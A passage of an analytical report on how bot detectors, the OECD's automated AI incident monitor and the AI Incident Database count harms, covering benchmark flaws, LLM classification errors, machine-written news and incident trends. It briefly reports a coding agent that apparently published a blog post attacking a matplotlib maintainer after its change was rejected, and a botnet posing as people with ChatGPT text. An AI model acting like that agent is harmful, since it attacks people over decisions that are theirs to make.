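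Gallwitz and Kreil also report that Botometer classed 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that the developers had added the members to the training data as examples of humans. If so, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's much better results for American politicians, also from spring 2019, overstate Botometer's accuracy.

### Benchmarks that one question can solve

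Published detectors often score close to 100% on standard test collections. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined whether the tests were too easy. On one of the most popular collections, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One such question was, in effect, whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". All the human accounts had, because they came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. On another collection, TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 87% for the best published model.

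These rules work poorly on most other collections. Hays and colleagues trained models on all the collections but one and tested them on the one left out. In seven of ten tests, balanced accuracy was 52 to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The three better results involved collections that overlapped or were built with similar methods. The models apparently used only basic counts such as followers and tweets, so a model with more detailed data might do somewhat better.

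Botometer's developers largely concede the point. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test and write that accuracy declines on accounts unlike those in the training data. For version 4, they trained a separate forest for each known kind of bot, such as spammers and fake followers, plus one for humans, and used the classification from the most confident forest. That worked better on unfamiliar accounts than one forest trained on everything. Hays and colleagues doubt that it goes far enough, because even among bots of one kind, simple rules could be used to identify which collection a bot came from. Adding more collections made in the same way would not produce a fair sample of bots.

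The developers also advise against a fixed cut-off. They recommend labelling accounts from the debate under study or, if that is impractical, comparing the full distributions of scores in two groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject this comparison too, because groups with the same share of bots can have differently shaped distributions. Many researchers used a fixed cut-off anyway. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the Covid-19 pandemic, cites an AUC of 0.99 for version 4, acknowledges that the tool makes mistakes, and then counts accounts above a threshold, noting that 0.5 is the usual choice.

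### The end of free data and the fox8 botnet

Botometer relied on data downloaded from Twitter. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company ended free access to its data in 2023, and Botometer stopped working within months. Its successor, Botometer X, has provided previously calculated scores since September 2024, so it is little help with newer accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data, but Yang and colleagues were unsure whether that would work in practice.

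*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes one of the first botnets to use language models. The researchers found it because its operator carelessly let accounts post ChatGPT's output unread, including stock refusals in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI language model. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100, 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Several of the rest linked to the same three dubious websites, and a search for those links turned up a network of 1,140 accounts, which Yang and Menczer named fox8 after one of the sites.

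The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted stolen selfies and followed and replied to one another. Botometer rated nearly all of them human. When the researchers averaged the scores that OpenAI's text detector of the time gave each account's posts, they could distinguish the bots fairly well from an equal number of human accounts. The detector then flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, but only a few of the 250 with the highest scores looked suspicious on inspection. Very short posts such as "thank you" and "amen" had scored high. Bots made up half of the test set but were rare on Twitter at large, so most of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

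A year earlier, Gallwitz and Kreil had written that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. The fox8 accounts come close, since they posed as people and used software to write their posts, although they were selling something and had no obvious political aim. Their number does not indicate how common such accounts were, because the search would have missed any operator who filtered out the refusals.

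### Detecting accounts run by language models

Newer detectors look for signals that a language model cannot remove by rewriting text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, tested whether an account's age, followers and number of posts are enough to identify bots. A detector using only these features did as well, within statistical error, as one that also used the text. Its performance held up when a program rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human writing.

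That is the most encouraging of the recent results, but there are two reasons for caution. First, most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, so operators can evidently obtain old accounts. Second, Hays and colleagues found quirks of data collection in account history. In one old benchmark, many of the bots could be identified by their creation date, probably because its creators had collected spam accounts soon after they were opened.

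*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained on 13 older datasets and tested on two newer ones not used in training, where it improved on existing methods. This is a fairer test because it resembles real use, in which a detector must classify bots that appeared after it was trained. The result still depends on how well people labelled the accounts.

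There is less evidence from other platforms. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector built for accounts run by language models. Its developers used only English-language posts on Twitter, did not thoroughly test it on older, script-driven bots, and warn that it may perform poorly on sites such as Facebook, Reddit and Weibo.

Simply asking a language model to identify bots does not work well either, at least with older models. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, tested versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral on TwiBot-20 and found accuracy of 46 to 67%. The single question about verification had reached 82% on the same collection.

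Another approach is to look for coordinated accounts, such as many that share the same links or repost the same messages at the same time. Yang and Menczer think this would have exposed fox8, whose accounts look ordinary individually. This approach finds networks run by humans as well as automated ones. It gives other researchers a list of accounts to inspect, but it does not show what share of a whole platform's accounts are bots, because it misses bots that act alone.

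### Whom the public suspects

Ordinary users also used Botometer to check whether accounts were bots, and its servers logged these checks. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed the logs from September 2020 to June 2023. After bulk requests by researchers and scripts were removed, 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts remained.

People often checked accounts that were in the news. Elmas counted a spike whenever at least five people checked the same account on one day. There were about 21 spikes a month until September 2021 and 75 a month after that. The largest came on August 5, 2022, when 217 people checked Musk's account while he was trying to get out of buying Twitter by arguing that it had understated its number of bots. Botometer gave him a human-like score of 0.30. Another cluster involved Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts in October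 2022, weeks after Musk had blamed a "bot attack" for the result of his poll on a peace plan.

Most of the accounts that people checked on Botometer did not score as bot-like. The median score was 0.35, and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more. People disproportionately checked accounts that posted about politics and cryptocurrency. They rarely checked fans of Korean pop music, who post in bulk under pseudonyms, but English-speaking users may seldom come across them. Suspicion was more informative when several people shared it. By August 2026, X had suspended 22% of the accounts that had ever had a spike in checks, compared with about 13% of checked accounts in general. However, suspension does not prove that an account was automated, and complaints about bots may rise only because bots are in the news.

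### What a quoted bot share means

Published bot shares often count different things. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser list several based on Botometer: 9.9% of German parties' followers, 19% of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, and two thirds of tweets linking to popular websites. Ng and Carley more recently estimated that bots generate roughly 20% of social media conversation about global events, a figure Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) repeat in *When Nobody Around Is Real*. Bots' share of posts can be much larger than their share of accounts. If 5% of accounts are bots and each posts five times as much as a person, they produce 21% of the posts.

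The same share of flagged accounts can result from very different numbers of bots, depending on Botometer's error rates. Suppose a study flags 12.5% of accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil found in May 2019 that the tool flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 64% of a list of known bots. At those rates, about 1% of the study's accounts are bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test that spring, which used a higher cut-off, implies that the tool flagged about 2.5% of humans and 20% of bots. At those rates, 57% are bots. Readers cannot tell which figure is closer unless the study reports error rates for the accounts it examined.

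An analyst who tracks opinion about AI also cannot treat a bot share as the contamination share *c*. A bot share includes accounts that openly repost news or job offers, and it leaves out paid staff who post by hand under false names. It also doesn't show which side the false accounts take. Bot shares are more useful for comparison. For instance, an analyst could score the accounts on two sides of one argument with the same tool in the same week, check a random sample from each side by hand, and make the list of flagged accounts available to other researchers.

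## The OECD's automated incident monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles, not social media posts, so a network of fake accounts cannot add to it directly. Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that it also takes no submissions from the public, unlike the two other main incident databases, although the OECD is developing a way to accept them. For now, false and duplicate records can enter only through the news or the software that sorts it.

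The OECD's full definition of an AI incident includes indirect harm and harm from a series of events, and it lists four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

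Because a hazard only requires that one of these harms could plausibly follow, a great deal of news about AI can qualify.

### From article to entry

The monitor gets its articles from Event Registry, a service that gathers news from around the world. The OECD says Event Registry takes in over 150,000 articles a day, although its launch announcement gave 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event", and the monitor retrieves the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition.

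The OECD calls the outlets reputable, but says it is not affiliated with them or with the news aggregators it also uses, and that it "does not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of what they publish. Aggregators republish other people's stories, so the data contain copies. Ten copies of a story produce only one entry if Event Registry recognises them as the same story. That should be easy for reprints and harder for rewrites with a new headline and angle, which language models can produce in bulk.

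Next, language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. GPT-4o mini reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o checks the rest. They process about 1,000 AI-related events a day, of which only 10 to 30 become entries. Because so few events qualify, small error rates matter. If the models wrongly accepted 1% of the irrelevant events, they would add nearly ten false entries a day, about a third of the output on a day with 30 entries and almost all of it on a day with 10.

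The OECD's methodology page gives no error rates. *RiskNet* (2026), which covers a separate dataset of AI risk incidents, reports a test of a similar step on 2,000 AI-related articles that three people had labelled. Of the articles a language model flagged as risk incidents, 95.5% were genuine, and the model found 97.2% of the genuine ones. A smaller share of its flags would probably be genuine on the OECD's events, because genuine cases are rarer there.

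The models then classify each article in an event separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. If no article qualifies, the monitor drops the event. This rule corrects mistakes only if they are independent. Suppose the models label 80% of articles correctly. A majority of nine independent articles would then be right 98% of the time. If all nine are rewrites of one agency story, the models will tend to make the same mistakes on all of them, and the figure stays close to 80%. Rewrites of a sensational version can also outnumber a careful report by the one outlet that checked the facts.

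Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three articles and fills in details such as the type of harm. The software picks the articles from different outlets, based on each outlet's rank in its country. This favours large outlets, but all three may still run the same agency story. Finally, the software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event. Since this step compares machine-written summaries, a mistake in one of them can lead the system to miss a match.

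The process runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier. The OECD warns that articles published later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Mengesha and colleagues also think the four-day window probably splits single incidents across several entries. Lawsuits and investigations attract new coverage for months, and a site that rewrites old stories for search traffic may publish long after the original. Comparing summaries should catch some of these repeats.

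The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does not catch every duplicate, even among entries from the same day. On December 4, 2026, it gained two entries about Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 amid fears that AI would break its encryption. The software also merges events that have little in common. One entry from December 5 combines Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot, proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and military robots from the Chinese arms maker Norinco. A September entry combines a hack by OpenAI's agents with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Duplicates raise the count and merging lowers it, so without figures for both, it is unclear whether the total is too high or too low.

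### Ten entries a day or thirty

The methodology page gives the monitor's output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Each figure may be correct for a different year. The monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, or 11 a day, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Between November 10 and December 5, 2026, the total on the OECD's list rose from about 18,935 to about 19,660, an average of about 29 a day.

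If so, daily output has nearly tripled in about a year. More harm, more coverage and changes to the software could all have contributed. The software has evidently changed, because the explanations for recent entries use two categories, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", that the methodology page does not mention.

The OECD is also revising its older records. It sorted articles with traditional machine-learning techniques until November 2024 and is now re-sorting the earlier records with language models. Swiss Re's ranking of industries, published in 2024, used 13,398 incidents from the monitor. Two years later, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, 14,530 records in all. Adding the roughly 4,000 reports from 2025 to Swiss Re's figure would already give more than 17,000. Unless the two counts cover different periods, the OECD has removed or merged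 thousands of older records. Totals recorded at different times are therefore not comparable, and a trend should come from a single download.

### A demonstration recorded as harm

One entry, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Undermine Public Opinion Polls in the US*, concerns a study at Dartmouth College (which the summary calls Dartmouth University). A researcher built a program that fills in surveys while posing as a person, and calculated how few of its answers would change the result of election polls. He showed that the polls were vulnerable but did not corrupt any of them.

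The machine-written summary describes this as "manipulation" that threatens democratic processes "by corrupting critical data at scale". The entry is labelled an AI incident. According to the explanation, "The harm is realized, not just potential", because the study shows how generated answers can drastically alter survey outcomes. The model has treated evidence that generated answers can do this as evidence that they have, but under the OECD's definitions the study describes a hazard.

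The majority rule did not correct the mistake. If the OECD followed its published method, "incident" was also the most common label among the articles. News reports may have exaggerated the study, or the model may have misread accurate reports in the same way each time. A detector of AI-written text would not help, because the mistake can arise even if people wrote every article.

Other entries show that the software does not apply the distinction consistently.

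| Entry | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth survey study | A researcher showed that a program could distort polls | Incident |
| Study of AI agents by the start-up Emergence | Agents in simulated environments developed a shorthand that people could not follow | Hazard |
| Romance scam in Taiwan | Bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from losing money | Incident |
| Planned school attack in Argentina | Police raided a teenager's home before any attack took place | Hazard |

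In the Taiwanese case, the model wrote that the harm had been "narrowly averted" but still chose the label "incident". Sometimes an entry's summary and explanation contradict each other. A November entry covers a warning by the police commissioner of Hyderabad, India. According to the summary, hackers using AI agents have already caused significant financial fraud, but the explanation for the label "hazard" is that no actual harm has occurred.

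### Warnings, forecasts and company news

The 20 newest entries on December 5, 2026 were 8 incidents and 12 hazards. Five of the hazards came from the worry that AI will soon break common encryption: the two Bitcoin entries, a $10 million fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a decision by Google and Mozilla to drop an encryption standard, and calls for banks to upgrade their systems. Three more were warnings by Bill Gates, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the head of the British intelligence service MI6. One of the incidents, an allegation that US officials had obstructed investigations into AI chip smuggling, does not appear to have involved any action by an AI system.

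Twenty entries from two days are a small sample, and encryption was in the news that week. But the November list is similar. It includes a forecast that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components, and Norwegian limits on new data centres.

*RiskNet* separates reports of concrete events from reports that only discuss risk. In a random sample of 2,000 AI news reports, it classes 193 as events, 407 as discussion and 1,400 as irrelevant, so about two thirds of the reports on AI risk described no particular event. Many such discussions count as hazards under the OECD's definition. On the list, the OECD calls the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", which is a fair description of what it measures. A count of how often AI causes harm should at least leave out the hazards, which made up 37% of the records that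 Mengesha and colleagues counted.

Some entries come from claims by companies with a commercial interest in the subject. One November incident is based on a survey by SHL, which sells hiring assessments. SHL reported that 19.1% of American workers replaced by AI were later asked to return. A December incident about phishing in Hungary is based on a report by Microsoft, which sells security software. Both companies' findings may be accurate, but a company can create an entry by publishing a striking number that newspapers repeat. Language models make it easier to write both the press release and the articles that repeat it.

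### How much of the news is machine-written

The largest check of American newspapers for AI-generated text is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Jenna Russell and colleagues. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled about 5% as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and machine writing. Some members of the team work for Pangram, but false positives are unlikely to explain the result, because the detector flagged only five of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's launch.

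The detector flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. The monitor bases its summary on the three highest-ranked outlets, which are less likely to use machine text, but it counts every article equally towards the label. If three small papers covered an event independently, the chance that at least one article contained machine-written text would be about 25%, compared with about 5% for three large papers.

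Detection results also varied by subject and language. On average, Pangram rated science and technology articles 16% likely to be AI-written, against 5% for crime and 4% for war. Much AI news presumably falls under science and technology. The detector flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, compared with 8% of English ones. The monitor covers many countries, but the non-English articles all came from American papers and about 80% of the flagged ones were in Spanish, so the 31% figure is a poor guide to the press in Hungary or Vietnam.

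A machine-written article about a real accident is still evidence that the accident happened, but it may contain false details. When the team checked 100 articles from each group by hand, it found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. A wrong date could make one event look like two, and a false claim about injuries could cause a hazard to be recorded as an incident.

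At these rates, about 2 in every 100 articles in the whole collection were AI-generated and contained such an error, and 4 or 5 in every 100 were human-written and contained one. AI-generated articles would account for about a third of the faulty articles, though they make up a twentieth of the total. This estimate leaves out errors in mixed articles, which the team did not check. Readers can seldom tell which kind of article they are reading, because only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed the use of AI.

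The team also found one publication, the Argonaut, that was entirely machine-written and attributed its articles to invented reporters. The OECD's description does not make clear whether Event Registry includes such sites. If it does, each one could add articles that count towards an event's label.

Synthetic text can also enter the news less visibly, through press releases. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024, language models had written or altered up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. The UN figure comes from 15,919 releases by 97 country teams. Liang's team compared the wording of large batches of releases with that of releases from before ChatGPT, which gives an overall share but doesn't identify individual machine-written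 texts. Reporters can pass on such text unknowingly. Russell's team found an article in the Calexico Chronicle, a Californian paper, that the detector classed as human-written although it contained a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated.

No published study seems to have traced machine-written text into the monitor. Because each entry lists its articles, a researcher could draw entries at random, run their articles through a good detector and count how many derive from one original. Until someone does this, the newspaper and press-release figures show what could reach the monitor, but nobody knows how many entries exist only because of machine-written text.

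### Outside checks

Nobody appears to have published a full audit of the monitor's labels either, but one recent study gives an idea of how many entries fail a stricter test. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings to American securities regulators. To build their list of incidents, they combined records from the monitor and two hand-curated databases, checked whether each of the monitor's reports involved actual harm to which an AI system had contributed, and merged duplicates. The final list had 9,001 incidents, with 6,129 from the monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases.

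The monitor held about 17,000 records at the time. If incidents made up the same share as in the count by Mengesha and colleagues, about 10,800 of these were labelled "incident". Some were left out of the monitor's total only because the other databases already had them. But even if all 2,872 incidents in those databases had a match in the monitor, about 1,800 labelled incidents, or about one in six, must have failed the check or duplicated another record. The real proportion is probably higher, since many incidents in the other databases will have had no match. This rough estimate assumes the team started from the complete list, and some of the rejections may be matters of judgement.

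Company filings cannot serve as an independent count of AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues could match 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after the event, and the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them.

In an earlier check, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) searched the monitor on August 1, 2024 for American events since January 2023 that affected workers. It found 600 events, based on 6,744 news reports. The software had marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of the whole database, and in arts and entertainment the figure was 70%. Ledford argues that relying on news probably over-represents such sectors, because the press covered the Hollywood strikes heavily regardless of how much AI threatened workers there. The category "workers" also included both people whose jobs AI might replace and the engineers who build it.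 Ledford concluded that neither the monitor nor the AI Incident Database was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers. The monitor's software has changed since then, but it still relies on news.

Human editors make debatable choices as well. Agarwal and Nene examined six entries from one of the hand-curated databases and thought three might not count as AI incidents, depending on the definition. They recommend regular audits for misreporting and misclassification. Such audits would be even more useful for an automated monitor, because its software can repeat the same mistake every day.

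### Trends and the share of AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a declining share, and others come and go. The OECD presents these as patterns in media reports, which it says probably capture only a subset of all incidents.

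A harm's share of reports can fall without the harm becoming rarer. If privacy reports stay at 100 a month while the total grows from 500 to 1,000, their share falls from 20% to 10%. A surge in rewritten stories about deepfakes would lower every other theme's share in the same way.

The OECD also compares incidents with all AI news. At the AAAI conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related events remained stable. On the monitor's list, the OECD now says the share has fallen. This comparison adjusts for growing press interest in AI, but machine-written filler can also inflate the amount of other AI news, which lowers the share. If 30 of 1,000 events a day are incidents or hazards, the share is 3%. Adding 200 machine-written events about new products lowers it to 2.5%, even though the amount of harm is the same.

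## The AI Incident Database and a report with invented quotations

The AI Incident Database also relies mostly on press reports, but human editors decide what goes into it. In February 2026, the press coverage of one AI incident became a separate incident.

On February 11, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun apparently published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and take actions with little supervision. MJ Rathbun had proposed a change to matplotlib's code, and the project had closed the proposal. The story went viral, and the technology news site Ars Technica covered it on February 13.

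The article quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. He pointed this out, and the site retracted the article. According to Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026), the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed in a note to readers that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and said the error appeared to be isolated. Two days after publication, Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who wrote the article with a colleague, took full responsibility. He wrote that he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact quotations from his source material. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for exact quotations. He said that he and his colleague had written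 the article's text themselves and that the colleague had no part in the mistake. Ars Technica had dismissed Edwards by the end of the month.

The database lists the agent's post as Incident 1373 and the article as Incident 1392. The invented quotations did not create a false incident, since the post existed and other outlets covered it too. If nobody had complained, the article could have been filed with the other reports under Incident 1373, which would have made details in the record wrong but left the count unchanged. Shambaugh did complain, so the article became a separate incident and the count went up by one.

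Editors who work from published reports can only record the press errors that somebody catches. Shambaugh was likely to read an article about himself, and he knew what he had said. A text detector would probably have missed the problem, because two people had written the rest of the article. The same kind of mistake had already happened in October 2025 at the Norwegian news agency NTB, whose stories other outlets reprint. NTB withdrew a report about the telecoms company Telenor after an AI tool had allegedly introduced fabricated quotations (Incident 1265).

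### From a submission to an ID

Anyone can submit a report through a public web form, and an editor reviews it before it enters the database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, and anonymous contributors had sent the rest. Most submissions are news articles, though some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of submitters had sent hundreds of reports each while most had sent one, and that the top submitters were current or former editors.

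The editors group all reports on the same event under one ID, so a hundred rewrites of one story would add reports but no incidents, provided the editors recognise them as rewrites. In March 2025, according to Richards and colleagues, the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. The editors can also file a new case as a "variant" under a known incident's ID if it has the same causes, harms and AI system.

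The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* (2026) has five reports: a 404 Media story about the retraction, Fisher's note, the Futurism article, a commentary in Jezebel, and the policy on AI use that Ars Technica published later. The editors marked Fisher's two pieces as responses from the organisation involved. Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of new incidents have had such a response since the editors began recording them. Software assigned some of the entry's labels, including "misinformation" as the type of risk and a human as the main cause.

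The description of Incident 1392 still calls the text "purportedly AI-generated", although Fisher had confirmed that it was. This caution is deliberate. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and state that the database does not judge whether every claim is true. Most incident titles contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". A reader of a single entry can see this doubt, but a count of entries leaves it out. The count includes, for example, videos that a newspaper called deepfakes but that someone may have edited by hand.

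### Cases that are hard to count

The definition requires that something has already happened. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how reports of risks that had not yet caused an event piled up in the review queue during the database's first two years. The editors now file these separately as "issues", which roughly correspond to the OECD's hazards.

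Real events can be just as difficult to record. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and described four recurring problems.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the consequences lasted for years. The editors recorded this as one incident, but they could have recorded one for each family. Other harms repeat. The press may report a dozen crashes involving the same driver-assistance system only as one investigation, without enough detail to separate them. Some harms affect society without an identifiable victim, such as YouTube's recommendations allegedly steering people who doubted an election result towards videos about electoral fraud. Some facts are also impossible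 to establish, especially whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

As a result, the incidents behind each ID vary greatly in scale. Among those the editors added between November 2025 and January 2026, one involves a self-driving car that reportedly killed a cat, and another involves investment advertisements that cost 5,000 Swedes 500 million kronor.

### Why the IDs are multiplying

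Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, publishes a roundup of new IDs every few months. The following growth figures come from his posts and the latest ID in early November 2026.

| Period | New IDs | Number | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
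| August to early November 2026 | 1619–1812 | 194 | about 60 |

The pace nearly doubled in a year, but an ID reflects when an editor created the entry, and the event may be much older. Of the first 122 IDs in the batch from May to July, only 41 have an incident date in those months. The oldest event dates from 2020.

Where the editors choose to look also affects the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, writes that fake videos around Kosovo's election in June led him to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases. Of the 25 IDs in the batch's category for political influence operations, 14 concern Kosovo. The category had 16 IDs in the previous batch, so it seems to have grown by more than half, but without Kosovo it would have shrunk to 11. Some of the Kosovo cases would probably have reached the database anyway because of the election. Atherton's *AI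 Incident Roundup* for February to April describes similar searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites, which turned up Bulgarian and Croatian health scams from 2024.

Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The searches improve the database as an archive by adding cases that English-language media ignored, but they also make its growth harder to interpret. Forecasts of the number of IDs depend partly on how the editors will spend their time. At the end of January 2026, a forecaster who extended the pace of the previous three months would have expected an ID of about 1685 by the end of October. A few days after the end of October, the actual figure was 127 higher.

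### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that an AI system was involved.
3. A record of the harm exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition.

Because an event must pass all six filters, small differences multiply. If a type of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases reach the database (0.9 to the sixth power). With a 60% chance at each filter, only 5% do. Dramatic, new harms to individual English speakers are the most likely to get through. The matplotlib story had most of these features, and the editors had IDs for both the post and the article within the same quarter. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring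 program that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the program.

A false report can pass more easily through the filters that cause real harms to go missing. Whoever invents an incident also supplies the harm and the AI system that caused it, so the first two filters don't apply. Someone who wants attention will presumably invent something dramatic and new, which helps the report pass the fourth and fifth. The editors can still reject it, but their test is whether it describes an alleged harm, and a good fake will meet that test.

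### Separating harm from exposure

Let *E* be the exposure, meaning how much people use AI, *h* the harm per use, and *i* the probability that a harm passes all six filters. If every harm counts once, the number of recorded incidents is

*N* = *E* × *h* × *i*.

If *N* doubles while use triples and *i* stays the same, harm per use has fallen by a third. If *i* has halved because journalists no longer find such cases newsworthy, harm per use has risen by a third. Without some knowledge of *i*, we can't tell from the count whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous.

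Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately, from whatever sources exist, and compare two periods. They start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what time. They call a trend "mitigating" if exposure rises and harm per use falls, "escalating" if both rise, "concentrating" if exposure falls and harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall. If the evidence is too weak to choose, they leave the trend unclassified.

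Their study estimates how often chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, mainly from usage data, and also tests what the incident databases can contribute. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many cases each one covered. For 2024 it found two entries, each about one suicide. For 2025 it found 12, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases in total.

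Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people. Three reported safety tests in which researchers had provoked bad answers, and the other three summarised a wider problem. Almost all of the implied cases come from two of those summaries, an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm and a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. From 2024 to 2025, the number of entries rose sixfold, the number of entries about individual people threefold, and the implied number of cases at least 5,000-fold. The estimate from usage data, which Mengesha and colleagues prefer, rose by a factor of about 1.7.

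The same exercise with the OECD's monitor gave 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. On this topic, at least, most of the monitor's apparent growth came from repeated and general coverage.

Mengesha and colleagues use the databases to set a minimum, reasoning that the true harm cannot be smaller than the harm on record. That holds only if the records are true and count the right thing. OpenAI's statement covered users who showed signs of suicidal thinking but did not establish how many of them ChatGPT had failed, so even the figure of 10,014 is not a firm minimum. This uncertainty made little difference here because the main estimate for 2025 was 4 million. The final classification was "mitigating", with a weight of 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for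 "escalating". These weights depend on the researchers' rough guesses about how far off each estimate might be.

The method works less well for deliberate harm because scammers don't report how many people they target, and failed attempts rarely become public. The researchers could not classify the trend in deepfake scams, although scams and impersonation were the largest category in each of Atherton's last two batches.

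### An index for insurers

The database's counts and analyses also reach people who never look at individual entries. Atherton writes that an article in The Guardian in February 2026 reported on the database's analysis of deepfake fraud as an industry. That analysis drew largely on press reports, so the article was reporting on a pattern in earlier press coverage.

Insurers have a more direct use for the counts. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, and has contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies. They include Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database and also worked on the framework by Mengesha and colleagues.

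Trout and colleagues built an incident index by averaging four series, each set to 1 in 2023:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or leading-edge AI
- OpenAI's published figures on harmful content
- Anthropic's figures on harmful content and banned accounts
- lawsuits about such systems, which numbered 173 from 2023 to 2025

A second index, for usage, combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which has double weight. By 2025 the incident index had reached about 3.8 and the usage index about 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. The report interprets this as a sign that the systems are becoming more reliable.

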